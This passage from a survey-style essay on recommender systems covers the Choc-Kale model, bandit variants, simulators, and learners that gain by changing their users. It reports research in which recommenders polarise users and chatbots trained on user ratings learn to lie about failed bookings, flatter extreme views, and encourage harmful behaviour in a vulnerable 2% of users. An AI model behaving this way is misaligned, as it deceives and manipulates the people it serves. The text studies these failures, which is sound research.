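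| Item number | Engagement, Choc | Engagement, Kale | Total so far, Choc | Total so far, Kale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 2.21 | 2.23 | 21.2 | 19.1 |
| 17 | 1.95 | 2.44 | 37.7 | 37.8 |
| 100 | 0.66 | 3.48 | 132 | 295 |
| Long run | 0.24 | 3.81 | | |

Choc gets more engagement per item for the first eight items. Kale gets more from the ninth item on, and its total has caught up by the seventeenth. In the long run, Kale gets 16 times as much engagement as Choc.

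Kale doesn't win for all values of the parameters. Comparing the two long-run rates shows that it wins only if

τ / (1 − β) > ln(appeal of Choc / appeal of Kale).

Here the left side is 3 and the right side is about 0.22, so Kale wins easily.

### What a short test would find

Suppose a platform runs an A/B test in which one group sees only Choc and the other only Kale, and each user sees five items. The Choc group's average total is 12.1 and the Kale group's is 10.3, so Choc wins by 18%. As with the two headlines, adding users would only make the platform more certain of the result, and the test would have to run longer for the result to change.

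How much longer depends on how quickly people use the service. If they see one item a day, the totals cross after 17 days, slightly longer than the one to two weeks that Kohavi, Tang and Xu give as an example of a short test. If satisfaction changes a hundred times more slowly (β = 0.9999 and τ = 0.0003), the long-run rates stay the same, but the totals cross only after about 1,570 items. Someone who watches 50 videos a day would take about a month to see that many, and a seven-day test would put Choc ahead by about 19%.

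A test would never detect the effect if the platform tossed a coin for each item instead of for each user. Everyone would get the same mixture, and p would stay around 0. Choc would then average 2.5 and Kale 2.0, however long the test ran. The damage from each Choc item would fall equally on later Choc and Kale items, so it would cancel out of the comparison.

A contextual bandit has a similar problem even if it observes satisfaction perfectly. At every level of satisfaction, Choc gets 25% more engagement than Kale. A myopic learner therefore always picks Choc, and its reward falls towards 0.24 per item.

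### Why the slow effect is hard to learn

Reinforcement learning is the usual remedy for short-sightedness. The system estimates the total future reward that follows from each choice, rather than comparing only immediate rewards. In this example, showing one Choc item at the start, followed by Kale forever, gains 0.5 immediately. It reduces the reward from the next item by 0.06 and from each item after that by less, but these small losses add up to about 3.6. A system that could estimate them correctly would choose Kale.

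But noise can easily hide the losses. If engagement has a standard deviation of 0.5, the value that Mladenov and colleagues use, then by the usual sample-size formula it takes about 16 observations per group to detect the immediate gain and about 1,090 to detect the loss on the next item. Mladenov and colleagues say that in real systems, the effects of a recommendation policy on a user's state can build up over 10,000 to 100,000 interactions.

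They tested the problem with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the future value of each action in each state. When they added noise to the system's reading of satisfaction, the estimated values of Choc and Kale became almost indistinguishable at all but the highest levels of satisfaction, and the resulting policies were very poor. Making the system repeat each choice three or five times nearly doubled performance in the best case. Five Choc items in a row lower satisfaction more than one does, so the difference between the options is easier to detect. The drawback is that the system can't react to anything that happens during a run of repeats.

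### Long-term engagement is still engagement

A system that overcomes these difficulties will maximise long-term engagement, which is not the same as maximising satisfaction. In their own experiment, Mladenov and colleagues set β to 0.9, τ to 0.25 and the appeals of Choc and Kale to 8 and 2. Long-run engagement per item is then about 0.61 if the system always shows Choc, 1.85 if it always shows Kale, and 2.86 if it repeatedly shows two Kale items and one Choc item. The mixed pattern does best because the Kale items build up satisfaction, which increases engagement with the Choc item.

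Average satisfaction under this pattern is about 0.70, compared with 0.92 when the recommender shows only Kale. The recommender that plans ahead gets over 50% more engagement than it would by showing only Kale, but its users are about a quarter less satisfied. Their satisfaction is still far higher than under the myopic learner, which would drive it down to 0.08.

Some studies treat satisfaction and engagement as one goal. *FedSlate* (2024), which tests a recommender on a version of Choc-Kale, aims to maximise long-term satisfaction and engagement together. Christakopoulou et al. (2025) warn that a model trained only on engagement can miss what users say they want. Extending the time horizon helps only to the extent that people who are worse off eventually engage less, as Choc-Kale assumes they do.

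### RecSim and later simulators

The Choc-Kale experiments ran on RecSim, an open-source toolkit for building simulated recommendation environments. *RECSIM* (Ie, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) divides an environment into three parts. A document model generates the items, a user model generates simulated users and updates their state, and a choice model determines which of the recommended items a user picks. The researcher decides what information the recommender receives. It might receive an item's topic but not its quality, or a click but not the satisfaction behind it.

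Google's RecSim tutorial *Developing an Environment* (2019) uses Choc-Kale as its worked example. Each item has a "kaleness" between 0 and 1, and the user picks one of three recommended items. Under the tutorial's formula, the user is about 2.7 times as likely to click a pure Choc item as a pure Kale item shown beside it. Watch time is random, and its average depends on the user's satisfaction. The reward is the clicked item's watch time, so satisfaction affects the reward only by changing how long the user watches.

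This made Choc-Kale a convenient test for new algorithms, although Ie and colleagues advise against using the supplied environments as benchmarks except to study the specific phenomena they represent. They also say they don't expect anyone to deploy simulation-trained policies on live systems.

Later simulators draw more on real data. *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets* (2026) uses KuaiSim, which researchers built from logs of the video app Kuaishou. The logs include videos that the app inserted into ordinary feeds at random, which helps to separate people's tastes from the influence of the old recommender. KuaiSim simulates dislikes and six kinds of positive response, from clicking on a video to forwarding it. It also simulates when the user ends the session.

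Other recent simulators use language models as the users. The model receives a page of recommendations as text and replies with an action. In *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026), simulated users read item titles and short descriptions page by page, and can click an item to see a longer description. *PsyBer-Agent* (2026) pairs a psychology-based user agent with WebSim, a test platform that displays items in a grid, records impressions and clicks, and lets researchers swap in different recommenders. Such users can react to an item's content, which a user with a single number for satisfaction can't. However, while anyone can read and change the Choc-Kale rule for satisfaction, a language model's equivalent of β and τ is implicit in its training and prompt. This makes it harder to tell whether its simulated boredom or regret develops at a human pace.

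### Rewards that fall and recover

Theorists have also added user state to bandits one feature at a time, which lets them prove what each feature does. In a "rotting" bandit, an arm's average reward falls or stays the same as the system chooses that arm more often. *Rotting Bandits* (Levine, Crammer and Mannor, 2017) gives the example of an advertisement that becomes less effective each time the same person sees it.

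If the current average rewards are known, the best policy is to pick the arm with the highest one. Waiting gains nothing, because an unused arm keeps its value. The difficulty is learning these averages as they change. In one of Levine and colleagues' test cases, which lasts 30,000 rounds, one arm always gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives 1 for its first 7,500 uses and 0.4 after that. The best policy switches arms at the drop and collects 18,750. An algorithm that estimates the second arm's reward from its whole history would keep using that arm to the end, because its overall average never falls below 0.5 in 30,000 rounds, and would collect only about 16,500. Levine and colleagues' proposed algorithm avoids this by averaging only recent rewards.

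A reward can also fall because time passes, as with news. Seznec, Menard and colleagues (2020) prove in *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* that one algorithm can handle either kind of decline nearly as well as possible, but that no algorithm can guarantee good results when both occur together. Suppose that, over 100 rounds, a song is worth 1 per play and a news story is worth 0.5 per round until it expires after round 50. If the listener will tire of the song after 50 plays, the best plan is to show the news first and then play the song, for a total of 75. Always picking the currently better item gives only 50. But if the listener never tires of the song, playing it throughout gives 100, and the system can't find out whether the listener will tire of it until the news has expired.

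In a "rebounding" bandit, an arm's reward falls with use and recovers when the system stops using it. *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (Leqi, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues, 2020) gives each arm a satiation level. Each use raises the level by 1, and every round the level shrinks to a fraction γ of its value. The reward is the arm's base value minus a multiple of its satiation level.

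Suppose a recommender has three slots to fill and two songs with base values of 1.75 and 1. Let γ be 0.5 and the multiple 1. Playing the better song every time gives 1.75 + 1.25 + 1 = 4. Playing the weaker song in the middle gives 1.75 + 1 + 1.5 = 4.25, even though the better song would have earned more in that slot. A myopic learner misses this gain. But if all songs have the same base value and satiation pattern, picking the currently best song is optimal and produces a simple rotation.

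In both kinds of bandit, repeating an item reduces the reward from that item only, so the falling reward pushes the system towards variety. A Choc item, by contrast, lowers the reward from everything the user sees afterwards. A system that tracks each item's performance separately can detect that a user is bored with a song, but not which items made the user tired of the whole service.

### Users who leave and users who return

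Boredom can also end the relationship. In Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues' *Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits* (2022), a user who clicks stays for another recommendation, while a user who doesn't click may leave for good. If everyone has the same tastes and the system always shows the same category, the expected number of clicks before a user leaves is

click rate / [(1 − click rate) × probability of leaving after no click].

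Suppose sports articles have a click rate of 50%, but users leave 80% of the time when they skip one. A user shown only sports articles would click 1.25 times on average before leaving. If economics articles have a click rate of 40%, but users leave only 20% of the time when they skip one, the average is 3.33 clicks. An ordinary bandit that compares click rates would choose sports.

With more than one type of user, the best choice can change during a visit. In an example from Ben-Porat and colleagues, 40% of users are type X, and every user leaves after the first article they don't click.

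| | Click rate, type X | Click rate, type Y |
|---|---|---|
| Category 1 | 50% | 28% |
| Category 2 | 40% | 39% |

Category 2 has the higher average click rate for a new user. But type X users are slightly more likely to stay after each round, so they make up a growing share of those who remain. The optimal policy shows category 2 until the seventh recommendation and then switches to category 1. This gains less than 0.0001 clicks per user over always showing category 2. More generally, data on long-standing users describe the people who stayed, so a recommender tuned to them may suit newcomers badly.

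In this model, the platform has a reason to please users because it could otherwise lose them. The model can't show a conflict between clicks and welfare because, as Ben-Porat and colleagues point out, the number of clicks could equally stand for the user's own utility.

*Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) models the platform's revenue separately from the user's experience. Each item brings the platform some revenue and gives the user a good or bad experience. Good experiences add up and make the user more likely to continue. Users who have left can come back, but "friction" reduces the chance that they do. If an active user continues with probability *f*, an absent one returns with probability (1 − *c*) × *f*, where *c* is the amount of friction.

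Calvano and colleagues find that more friction can lead to more engagement when the platform chooses its content optimally. A simplified example, in which the type of content determines f, shows how. Lucrative content earns 1 per step and gives f = 0.8, while pleasant content earns 0.75 per step and gives f = 0.95.

| Friction (c) | Content | Share of time active | Revenue per step |
|---|---|---|---|
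| 0 | Lucrative | 80% | 0.80 |
| 0 | Pleasant | 95% | 0.71 |
| 0.75 | Lucrative | 50% | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | Pleasant | 83% | 0.62 |

Without friction, the platform chooses lucrative content, because users who leave soon come back anyway. With friction, losing a user loses the platform more revenue, so it switches to pleasant content. Users are then active 83% of the time instead of 80%, although revenue falls from 0.80 to 0.62. Engagement and user experience improve together here only because the model is built so that users stay because of good experiences.

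### Simulation as evidence

Mladenov and colleagues call Choc-Kale intentionally stylised. They justify its S-shaped curve by its resemblance to learning curves in psychology and in field data, but they didn't estimate its numbers, including β and τ, from users of any service. The conclusion depends on both β and τ. In the first example, if τ were 0.002 instead of 0.03, Choc would get more engagement forever, and the short test would be right.

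The direction of the effect is also an assumption. Suppose Choc items form a habit, so each one raises the user's later engagement and each Kale item lowers it. With the same numbers as the first example, Choc's long-run rate becomes 4.8 and Kale's 0.19. Engagement with the first item is still 2.5 for Choc and 2.0 for Kale, so data on first items can't distinguish the two models. In the habit model, planning ahead strengthens the case for showing Choc. The next section covers recommenders that gain by changing their users.

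RecSim's case studies show how much a comparison of algorithms can depend on the simulated users. Ie and colleagues compared a UCB bandit with a greedy recommender that knew only the average user's interests. When personal interests mattered much more than item quality, UCB had a click rate of 25.2% and the greedy recommender 17.6%. When interests mattered less, the rates were 9.8% and 9.6%, so the benefit of exploration depended largely on a parameter that the researchers chose.

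*Interactive Search Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) criticises RecSim's user and item models as too simple, and argues that the simulated populations are unlikely to be accurate without enough data to support them. Bugs are another risk, and *T-RECS* (2021) notes that they are more likely because most simulation studies build their own software from scratch. A shared toolkit reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. In the published RecSim tutorial, the formula raises exposure after a Kale item, while the code lowers it. The code also swaps the watch times of Choc and Kale but leaves the click rule unchanged. As a result, simulated users tend to click on the items that raise their satisfaction, the opposite of what the text describes.

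As with the mathematical models, none of this matters much for a counterexample. Choc-Kale shows that a version which wins a properly randomised short test need not win a long one on the same metric. Simple users can also help isolate a recommender's effects. *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (Yao, Halpern and colleagues, 2020) uses simulated people who always accept the top recommendation and have no preferences of their own, so any pattern in what they consume must come from the recommender. Yao and colleagues chose such users partly because they think realistic ones are at least as hard to build as a good recommender.

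A simulator can predict what will happen on a real platform only if it is calibrated, and few are. Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues (2024) write in *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems* that most simulations are stylised, predict short-term effects and have no connection to the rest of the production system. Their own simulator, an exception, covers the screen on which new YouTube Music users pick artists they like. They trained the simulated users on logs from several earlier versions of the screen and on what people listened to in the following weeks, then ran them against the production system. They report that the simulator reliably predicted how new versions performed on key metrics in live use.

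Picking artists is a much easier case than satisfaction that changes over months, because each session is short and every new user provides a fresh example. To estimate β and τ for a real service, a platform would have to keep different groups of users on different recommendation policies long enough for their satisfaction to diverge. Simulation is meant to replace this kind of long experiment.

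## Simulated recommenders that gain by changing their users

If a recommender is scored on how well it predicts clicks, its score can rise because it learns to predict better or because its users become easier to predict. Suppose half of a news site's visitors are type A, whose clicks the system predicts correctly 90% of the time, and half are type B, whose clicks it predicts correctly 60% of the time. Overall accuracy is 75%. If half of the type B visitors leave, accuracy rises to 80%, although the system has learned nothing. If they all stay but become as predictable as type A, accuracy rises to 90%.

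Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, name this effect auto-induced distributional shift, meaning a change in an algorithm's input data that the algorithm itself causes. For a recommender, this can be a change in who uses the service or in what interests each user. Such changes aren't always bad. For example, a good collision alarm changes its own data by making collisions rarer, as its designers intended.

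### Changing users by accident

A myopic learner should not learn to change its users, because any gain from doing so comes only in later rounds. Krueger and colleagues describe the incentive to do so as present but hidden. A different training method could reveal it, even with the same reward.

Users can still change while the incentive is hidden. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024) models a platform that never recommends harmful material, though users can find it elsewhere. If users' interests are fixed, the recommendations that get the most clicks also do the least harm, because users who click on them are not looking elsewhere. Adding a penalty for harm to the objective then does not change the best policy.

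If people's interests instead move towards what they consume, an item can get clicks today and also draw users towards harmful material off the platform. A system that treats users' interests as fixed will keep recommending it. In an experiment with film data and simulated users, policies that accounted for these changes did up to 77% better at combining clicks with low harm.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, propose a test for whether a recommender changes its users by accident or by exploiting its influence on their preferences, which they call user tampering. They compare the recommender with the one that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' preferences. If the two would make different recommendations, the real one is tampering; otherwise, any change it causes in its users is accidental.

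### A game against one's own past moves

Krueger and colleagues built a small test of whether a supposedly myopic learner stays myopic. It adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The learner plays against its own previous move, with the following rewards.

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
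| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round but reduces the next reward by 1. Always defecting therefore earns −0.5 per round, and always cooperating earns 0. A learner passes the test by defecting, because its task is to maximise only the current reward. If it mostly cooperates, it is benefiting from its effect on later rounds, as a recommender might benefit from its effect on users.

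A simple reinforcement learner on its own almost always passed. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. After a set number of steps, called the interval, an outer loop ranks the learners by their latest reward, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the learners often cooperated, although the reward had not changed.

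The table shows why. Suppose a learner cooperates with probability *c* in every round. Its previous move was then also cooperative with probability *c*, so its average reward is

c − 0.5c − 0.5 = (c − 1) / 2.

This is −0.05 for a learner that cooperates 90% of the time and −0.45 for one that cooperates 10% of the time. Cooperating still lowers the reward by 0.5 in that round, so the learner's own training pushes it towards defection. But the outer loop compares whole learners, and the cooperative ones have higher rewards because they cooperated in earlier rounds.

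Larger populations made failure more common, since they are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner. Shorter intervals also made failure more common, because they give the outer loop more chances to copy that learner. Some populations failed even with an interval of one step.

A learner can also fail without an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues tried Q-learning with no weight on future rewards and a random move 10% of the time, which in this game amounts to an epsilon-greedy bandit. It cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. When it switches to defecting, most of its defections soon follow other defections and earn −0.5. This lowers its average reward for defecting until it switches back to cooperating. The pattern appeared only from a specially chosen starting point. Otherwise, the algorithm always learned to defect.

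### The news environment

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Each step works as follows:

1. A user arrives. Types with higher loyalty to the service are more likely to appear.
2. The recommender, a small neural network trained to predict clicks, chooses an article for the top position.
3. The user clicks on an article according to their interests.
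4. That type's loyalty changes in proportion to its interest in the top article, and its interest in that kind of article grows.

The researchers compared 20 learners trained separately with 20 learners under an outer loop. Every ten steps, the loop replaced the least accurate learners with copies of the most accurate. Each copy of the environment kept its own users when its learner was replaced. The researchers ran 20 trials of each setup, using matching random seeds.

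With the outer loop, accuracy rose faster, the user base and users' interests drifted faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user.

Faster drift might only mean faster learning, since a recommender that quickly learns what each type of user likes will show it more consistently. Krueger and colleagues therefore also compared drift at equal levels of accuracy. Learners under the outer loop caused less drift than the others below 60% accuracy, but more above it. Extra drift suggests that more of the accuracy came from users who had become easier to predict. The researchers conclude that only fairly strong learners can exploit the effect. Their results held for other settings as long as the initial mix of users was roughly even and loyalty changed faster than interests.

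Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. The benefit of cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma then goes to the next learner to arrive, so cooperating no longer improves a learner's own ranking. Swapping reduced cooperation almost to the level seen without an outer loop, although up to 20% remained with ten learners and an interval of one step.

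In the news environment, swapping had no significant effect on drift under the outer loop. The copies of the environment start with identical users but diverge over time, so the best recommendations in one may be wrong in another. Krueger and colleagues think this makes the method unsuitable there.

### Repeated A/B tests as an outer loop

Keeping the winner of each A/B test and testing further changes against it resembles population-based training. Krueger and colleagues do not mention A/B tests, so this analogy is an inference from their results.

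A/B tests could plausibly favour recommenders that change their users, mainly because each user normally stays with one version throughout a test. If that version gradually makes its users click more, the later clicks count in its favour. This can happen without anyone intending it, even if every version is a myopic learner.

Some companies have automated much of the testing loop. *A/B Agent* (Jiang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Kuaishou that compares each tested version with the version it came from and with other variants of that earlier version, then proposes settings for the next test. It scores versions by their gains on target metrics, minus a penalty for any fall in "guardrail" metrics, which a change is not supposed to harm. In live use, the system raised the value of goods sold by 4.8% and improved every guardrail metric.

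YouTube uses a similar arrangement. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (2026) describes language-model agents that propose changes to YouTube's video ranking. A fast loop screens the proposals offline, and a slow loop runs A/B tests on the company's main business metrics. *RecHarness* (2026) describes these as an inner loop that uses easily computed proxy metrics and an outer loop that uses delayed business metrics. Gains on such metrics could come from better recommendations, changes in users, or both.

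In *When Both Sides Adapt*, Hannah Li (2026) shows how a change in users' behaviour can determine the result of a single A/B test. Her example compares two chatbots that help people write emails. Both succeed at 90% of routine requests, but the old one succeeds at 30% of difficult requests and the new one at 70%. Every user starts with a routine request. The new chatbot gives an excellent reply 80% of the time, compared with 10% for the old one, and an excellent reply encourages the user to try a difficult request next.

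| | Old chatbot | New chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Success in round 1 | 90% | 90% |
| Share of difficult requests in round 2 | 11% | 89% |
| Success in round 2 | 83% | 72% |
| Average success | 87% | 81% |

An A/B test on success rates would choose the old chatbot, even though the new one is at least as good at both tasks. Li notes that a chatbot could also raise its success rate by suggesting easy follow-up tasks. If a company repeatedly kept the chatbot with the highest success rate, it could end up selecting for this behaviour. This inference goes beyond Li's paper, which analyses individual comparisons, not repeated selection.

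A/B testing differs from population-based training in several ways. The simulated outer loop copies all of a learner's parameters, and with them any tendencies that arose by chance, whereas an A/B test usually compares a few deliberately designed versions. Each test also takes days or weeks, so there are fewer rounds of selection, and changes in users that appear after the test ends don't count towards a version's result.

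Random assignment also counteracts the effect between tests. If a company reassigns users at random for each new test, the people whom an earlier version changed are spread evenly across the new groups. This resembles context swapping, but the swap happens only between tests, so a version can still benefit from changes it causes during its own test.

Companies also tend to select for engagement rather than accurate predictions, so the risk is that users become more inclined to engage, whether or not they become easier to predict. People can also intervene. *MLE Agents* (2026) describes an automated system for improving search ranking in which people still set the objective, review the final model and control the online experiments. They can catch a harmful change in users only if they have some measure of it.

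A changing user base makes A/B test results harder to interpret. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) analyses a model in which better recommendations always attract more users in the long run. Even in this model, recommendation quality in an A/B test can favour one version while the rate at which users leave favours the other.

### Recommenders that plan ahead

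A system that maximises long-term reward can benefit from changing its users without an outer loop, because its objective already includes later engagement. Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated such a system recommending 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user, for example, starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the others. Whenever the system shows partisan users an article from the opposing side, they become more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%.

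A recommender trained with Q-learning on five types of user learned a three-stage strategy for left-wing users. For most of the first quarter of the session, it showed left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed the user's leaning. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing articles, even though these got few clicks. It then showed mostly left-wing articles, which the user had become more likely to click on. It did the reverse with right-wing users, but showed centrists what they already liked. It used the same strategies with types of user that were not in its training.

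Kasirzadeh and Evans also ran a simple bandit-like recommender, which chose sources at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the one that had done best. Its total reward was similar to that of Q-learning. They find this worrying because Q-learning kept learning the polarising strategy even though a safer one did about as well. The result also suggests that, in this environment, a platform could avoid most of the deliberate polarisation while losing few clicks.

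One possible fix is to reward the recommender for the engagement predicted by a fixed model of the user's preferences, so that it gains nothing by changing the user. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that such a system would serve people badly if they developed new interests on their own. The system would need some way to distinguish natural changes from those it caused.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, try to draw this distinction before a recommender goes live. They train a model on records of what past recommenders showed and what people chose. The model infers how users' preferences changed and predicts how they would change under a new recommender. The researchers use the preferences people would develop under random recommendations as a rough stand-in for natural change.

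They tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. The table gives the total value of the items users chose, measured by three sets of preferences.

| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

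The long-term recommender produced the most engagement, but its items had slightly negative value when judged by users' initial preferences. It had moved users towards preferences that made their choices less random, which allowed it to get more engagement. The myopic recommender moved users in the same direction, but less far.

The recommender with the penalty was trained to do well on all three measures, so its high scores in the last two columns are expected. The more useful result is that its engagement was 30% lower than the ordinary long-term recommender's, but only 8% lower than the myopic one's. When Carroll and colleagues trained the penalised recommender on the learned model of users instead of the true simulated users, its combined score fell only from 16.05 to 15.52.

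The method still requires an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, because nobody can observe preferences directly. Random recommendations are also a debatable baseline, because a person who sees random videos for a month may develop tastes they would not have developed without a recommender.

### Chatbots trained on user feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied a similar incentive in chatbots. They repeatedly trained a safety-tuned language model on positive and negative ratings from simulated users, whom other language models played. There were four settings:

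- In therapy-style conversations, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour, such as drug use, when users wanted encouragement.
- When a booking failed, it learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to discourage the user from making it.
- When users asked whether to try something harmful, it learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made them more likely to go ahead.
- In political conversations, it learned to agree strongly with whatever the user believed, including extreme views.

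In the first version of the therapy setting, every user rewarded harmful encouragement. Williams and colleagues then reduced the share of such users to 2%. The chatbot learned to recognise them from the information it had about each user, and it gave harmful encouragement only to them while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. Looking at the average user's experience would therefore reveal little about the harm.

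Standard benchmarks for flattery and toxicity often showed no difference after the training. Mixing in safety data had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting its main effect was that the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and more often steered users away from making them.

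Most of this behaviour exploits users as they already are. Only the setting about trying something harmful clearly depends on changing what a user does to get better ratings later. Conversations lasted one or two turns. When Williams and colleagues tried training on conversations of up to ten turns, the training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. The study is therefore better evidence that training on feedback can produce models that target vulnerable people than that it can produce models that change them over time.

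The experiments involved no real users, unlike the flattering ChatGPT update of 2025, which is discussed later. Williams and colleagues argue that the simulated ratings need to be realistic for only a small minority of users, since the chatbot can learn to single them out.

### Drift that the researchers built in

The drift in these simulations comes from rules that the researchers wrote, so the simulations can't show how easily real people change. Krueger and colleagues say that they built the drift into their news environment. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the rule that made users more partisan, and Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a long-term recommender would act on its incentive to change preferences.

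The design of the simulations did less to determine the differences between training methods. Users in the news environment followed the same rules with and without the outer loop, yet adding it increased the drift. In the political simulation, Q-learning came to polarise users even though a simpler strategy earned about as much reward. These results support the claim that if recommendations change people in ways that raise the measured reward, some training methods will favour those changes even though nobody asked for them.

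Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable or manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. Automated selection now runs on live platforms at YouTube and Kuaishou, but higher business metrics are not evidence that it selects for changes in users. Li's analysis is also theoretical, and Li calls for studies of how people change their requests when a company releases a new model.

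Kasirzadeh and Evans's test is difficult to apply to a live platform because it requires a version of the world in which recommendations don't affect people. A partial alternative is to compare versions of the recommender twice, once assigning each user to a version and once choosing a version at random for every recommendation. As with Choc-Kale, only the first design would pick up lasting effects on users. If the results differed, that would suggest that part of one version's performance comes from changes in its users. If these differences were consistently larger for winning versions than for losing ones, by more than chance would produce, that would be evidence that the company's tests were selecting for those changes.

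## Studies that ask people what they want

Researchers can test whether real people's preferences shift as they do in the simulations. They can also ask people whether they wanted what a system showed them, which clicks and viewing time don't measure.

### Do preferences stay fixed?

Leqi and colleagues ran a field test of the basic bandit model's assumption that preferences are fixed. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to read 50 comics and rate their enjoyment of each from 1 to 9. The comics came from five series: a family comic, an office comic, a gag comic and the work of two political cartoonists, one conservative and one liberal. Each series was an arm, and the rating was the reward.

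Two groups read the same 50 comics, ten from each of five series, and the comics within each series always came in the same order. One group of 40 people saw the series in rotation, while the other group of 38 read all ten comics from one series before starting the next. If people's enjoyment of a series were fixed, its average rating would be the same in both groups, apart from chance.

The table shows how much higher the average rating was when the series came in rotation.

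| Series | Everyone | Daily comic readers | Less frequent readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political (liberal) | 0.57 | −0.66 | 1.48 |
| Political (conservative) | 0.45 | −0.69 | 1.27 |
| Family | 0.29 | −0.39 | 0.78 |
| Gag | 0.13 | −0.56 | 0.64 |
| Office | 0.05 | −0.65 | 0.55 |

For the liberal cartoons, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.30 to 0.84. It is probably too narrow, because the researchers calculated it as if each rating came from a different person, although each participant gave ten ratings per series. The differences for the other political series and the family comic were also statistically significant, at a fairly lenient 10% level. These differences all appeared in sessions of under 30 minutes.

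Daily readers preferred blocks for every series, while everyone else preferred rotation. For the office comic, these preferences almost cancelled out, so a platform that looked only at the overall average would conclude that order made no difference. The subgroups were small, with 33 daily readers and 45 others.

The test shows that order matters, but not why. People may tire of a series when they see it ten times in a row, as in a rebounding bandit. But in the block sequence, the last series also came after 40 other comics, so people who were tired of reading comics in general would rate it lower too. That would be closer to Choc-Kale, where satisfaction with the whole service falls. Changing series could help if people were tired of one series, but not if they were tired of comics in general.

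Leqi and colleagues chose comics partly because few people have strong feelings about them beforehand, which makes shifts in preference easier to detect than with music, for example. Participants were also paid $7.50 to read 50 comics in one sitting, which may have caused boredom that ordinary use would not. The study therefore shows that the assumption of fixed preferences can fail quickly, but not how badly it fails on a real platform.

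### Enjoyment, hindsight and memory

A bandit algorithm used ratings to choose comics for some of the other participants, and the rest picked the next series themselves. The researchers also tested "explore-then-commit", an algorithm that tries every series in turn for a while and then shows only the one with the highest average rating.

| Who or what chose the comics | Total rating for 50 comics | Felt the comics captured their preferences well | Would rather choose for themselves |
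|---|---|---|---|
| Explore-then-commit | 324 | 77% | 59% |
| UCB | 324 | 75% | 50% |
| The participant | 319 | 81% | 72% |
| Fixed rotation | 317 | 78% | 63% |
| Thompson sampling | 312 | 73% | 68% |
| Epsilon-greedy | 308 | 80% | 59% |
| Fixed blocks | 302 | 63% | 66% |

The best bandit algorithm beat the fixed rotation, which ignored ratings, by only 8 points, or 0.16 per comic. Fifty rounds is a short time to learn someone's taste, and variety may have been worth nearly as much as personalisation.

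The first two columns also rank the methods differently. Epsilon-greedy had the second-lowest total rating but the second-highest share of people who felt, looking back, that the comics suited them. This is weak evidence, because the shares for epsilon-greedy (33 of 41 people) and UCB (30 of 40) are close. Leqi and colleagues describe these comparisons as exploratory.

The researchers then tested participants' memories. When people were shown three comics and asked whether they had read them, they were right at least 90% of the time in every group. When they were asked whether they had rated a comic 5 or more, they were right only about 70% of the time in most groups, and 58% in the group that saw fixed blocks. Guessing would give 50%. People remembered what they had read much better than how much they had liked it, which is a problem for any survey that asks about enjoyment afterwards.

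The bandits in this study used people's stated enjoyment as their reward, so the study can't show what happens when a system maximises clicks and people are asked later whether they wanted the result.

### What Twitter users said about their timelines

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) studied a system that did maximise engagement. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States and had them install a browser extension. The extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each user and hid them from view. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each user followed.

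Each participant then saw all these tweets in random order. For each one, they said whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it, answering "yes", "no" or "indifferent". They also answered questions about the emotions in the tweet and whether it was political.

The chronological timeline is a useful baseline because it reflects people's own choices of whom to follow. Someone who follows angry accounts will see angry tweets in both timelines, so any difference between the two comes from the ranking. But the algorithm also influences whom people follow over time, so the comparison doesn't fully separate their choices from its effects.

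The table shows the effect of Twitter's ranking compared with the chronological timeline, in standard deviations (SD).

| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| User wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |

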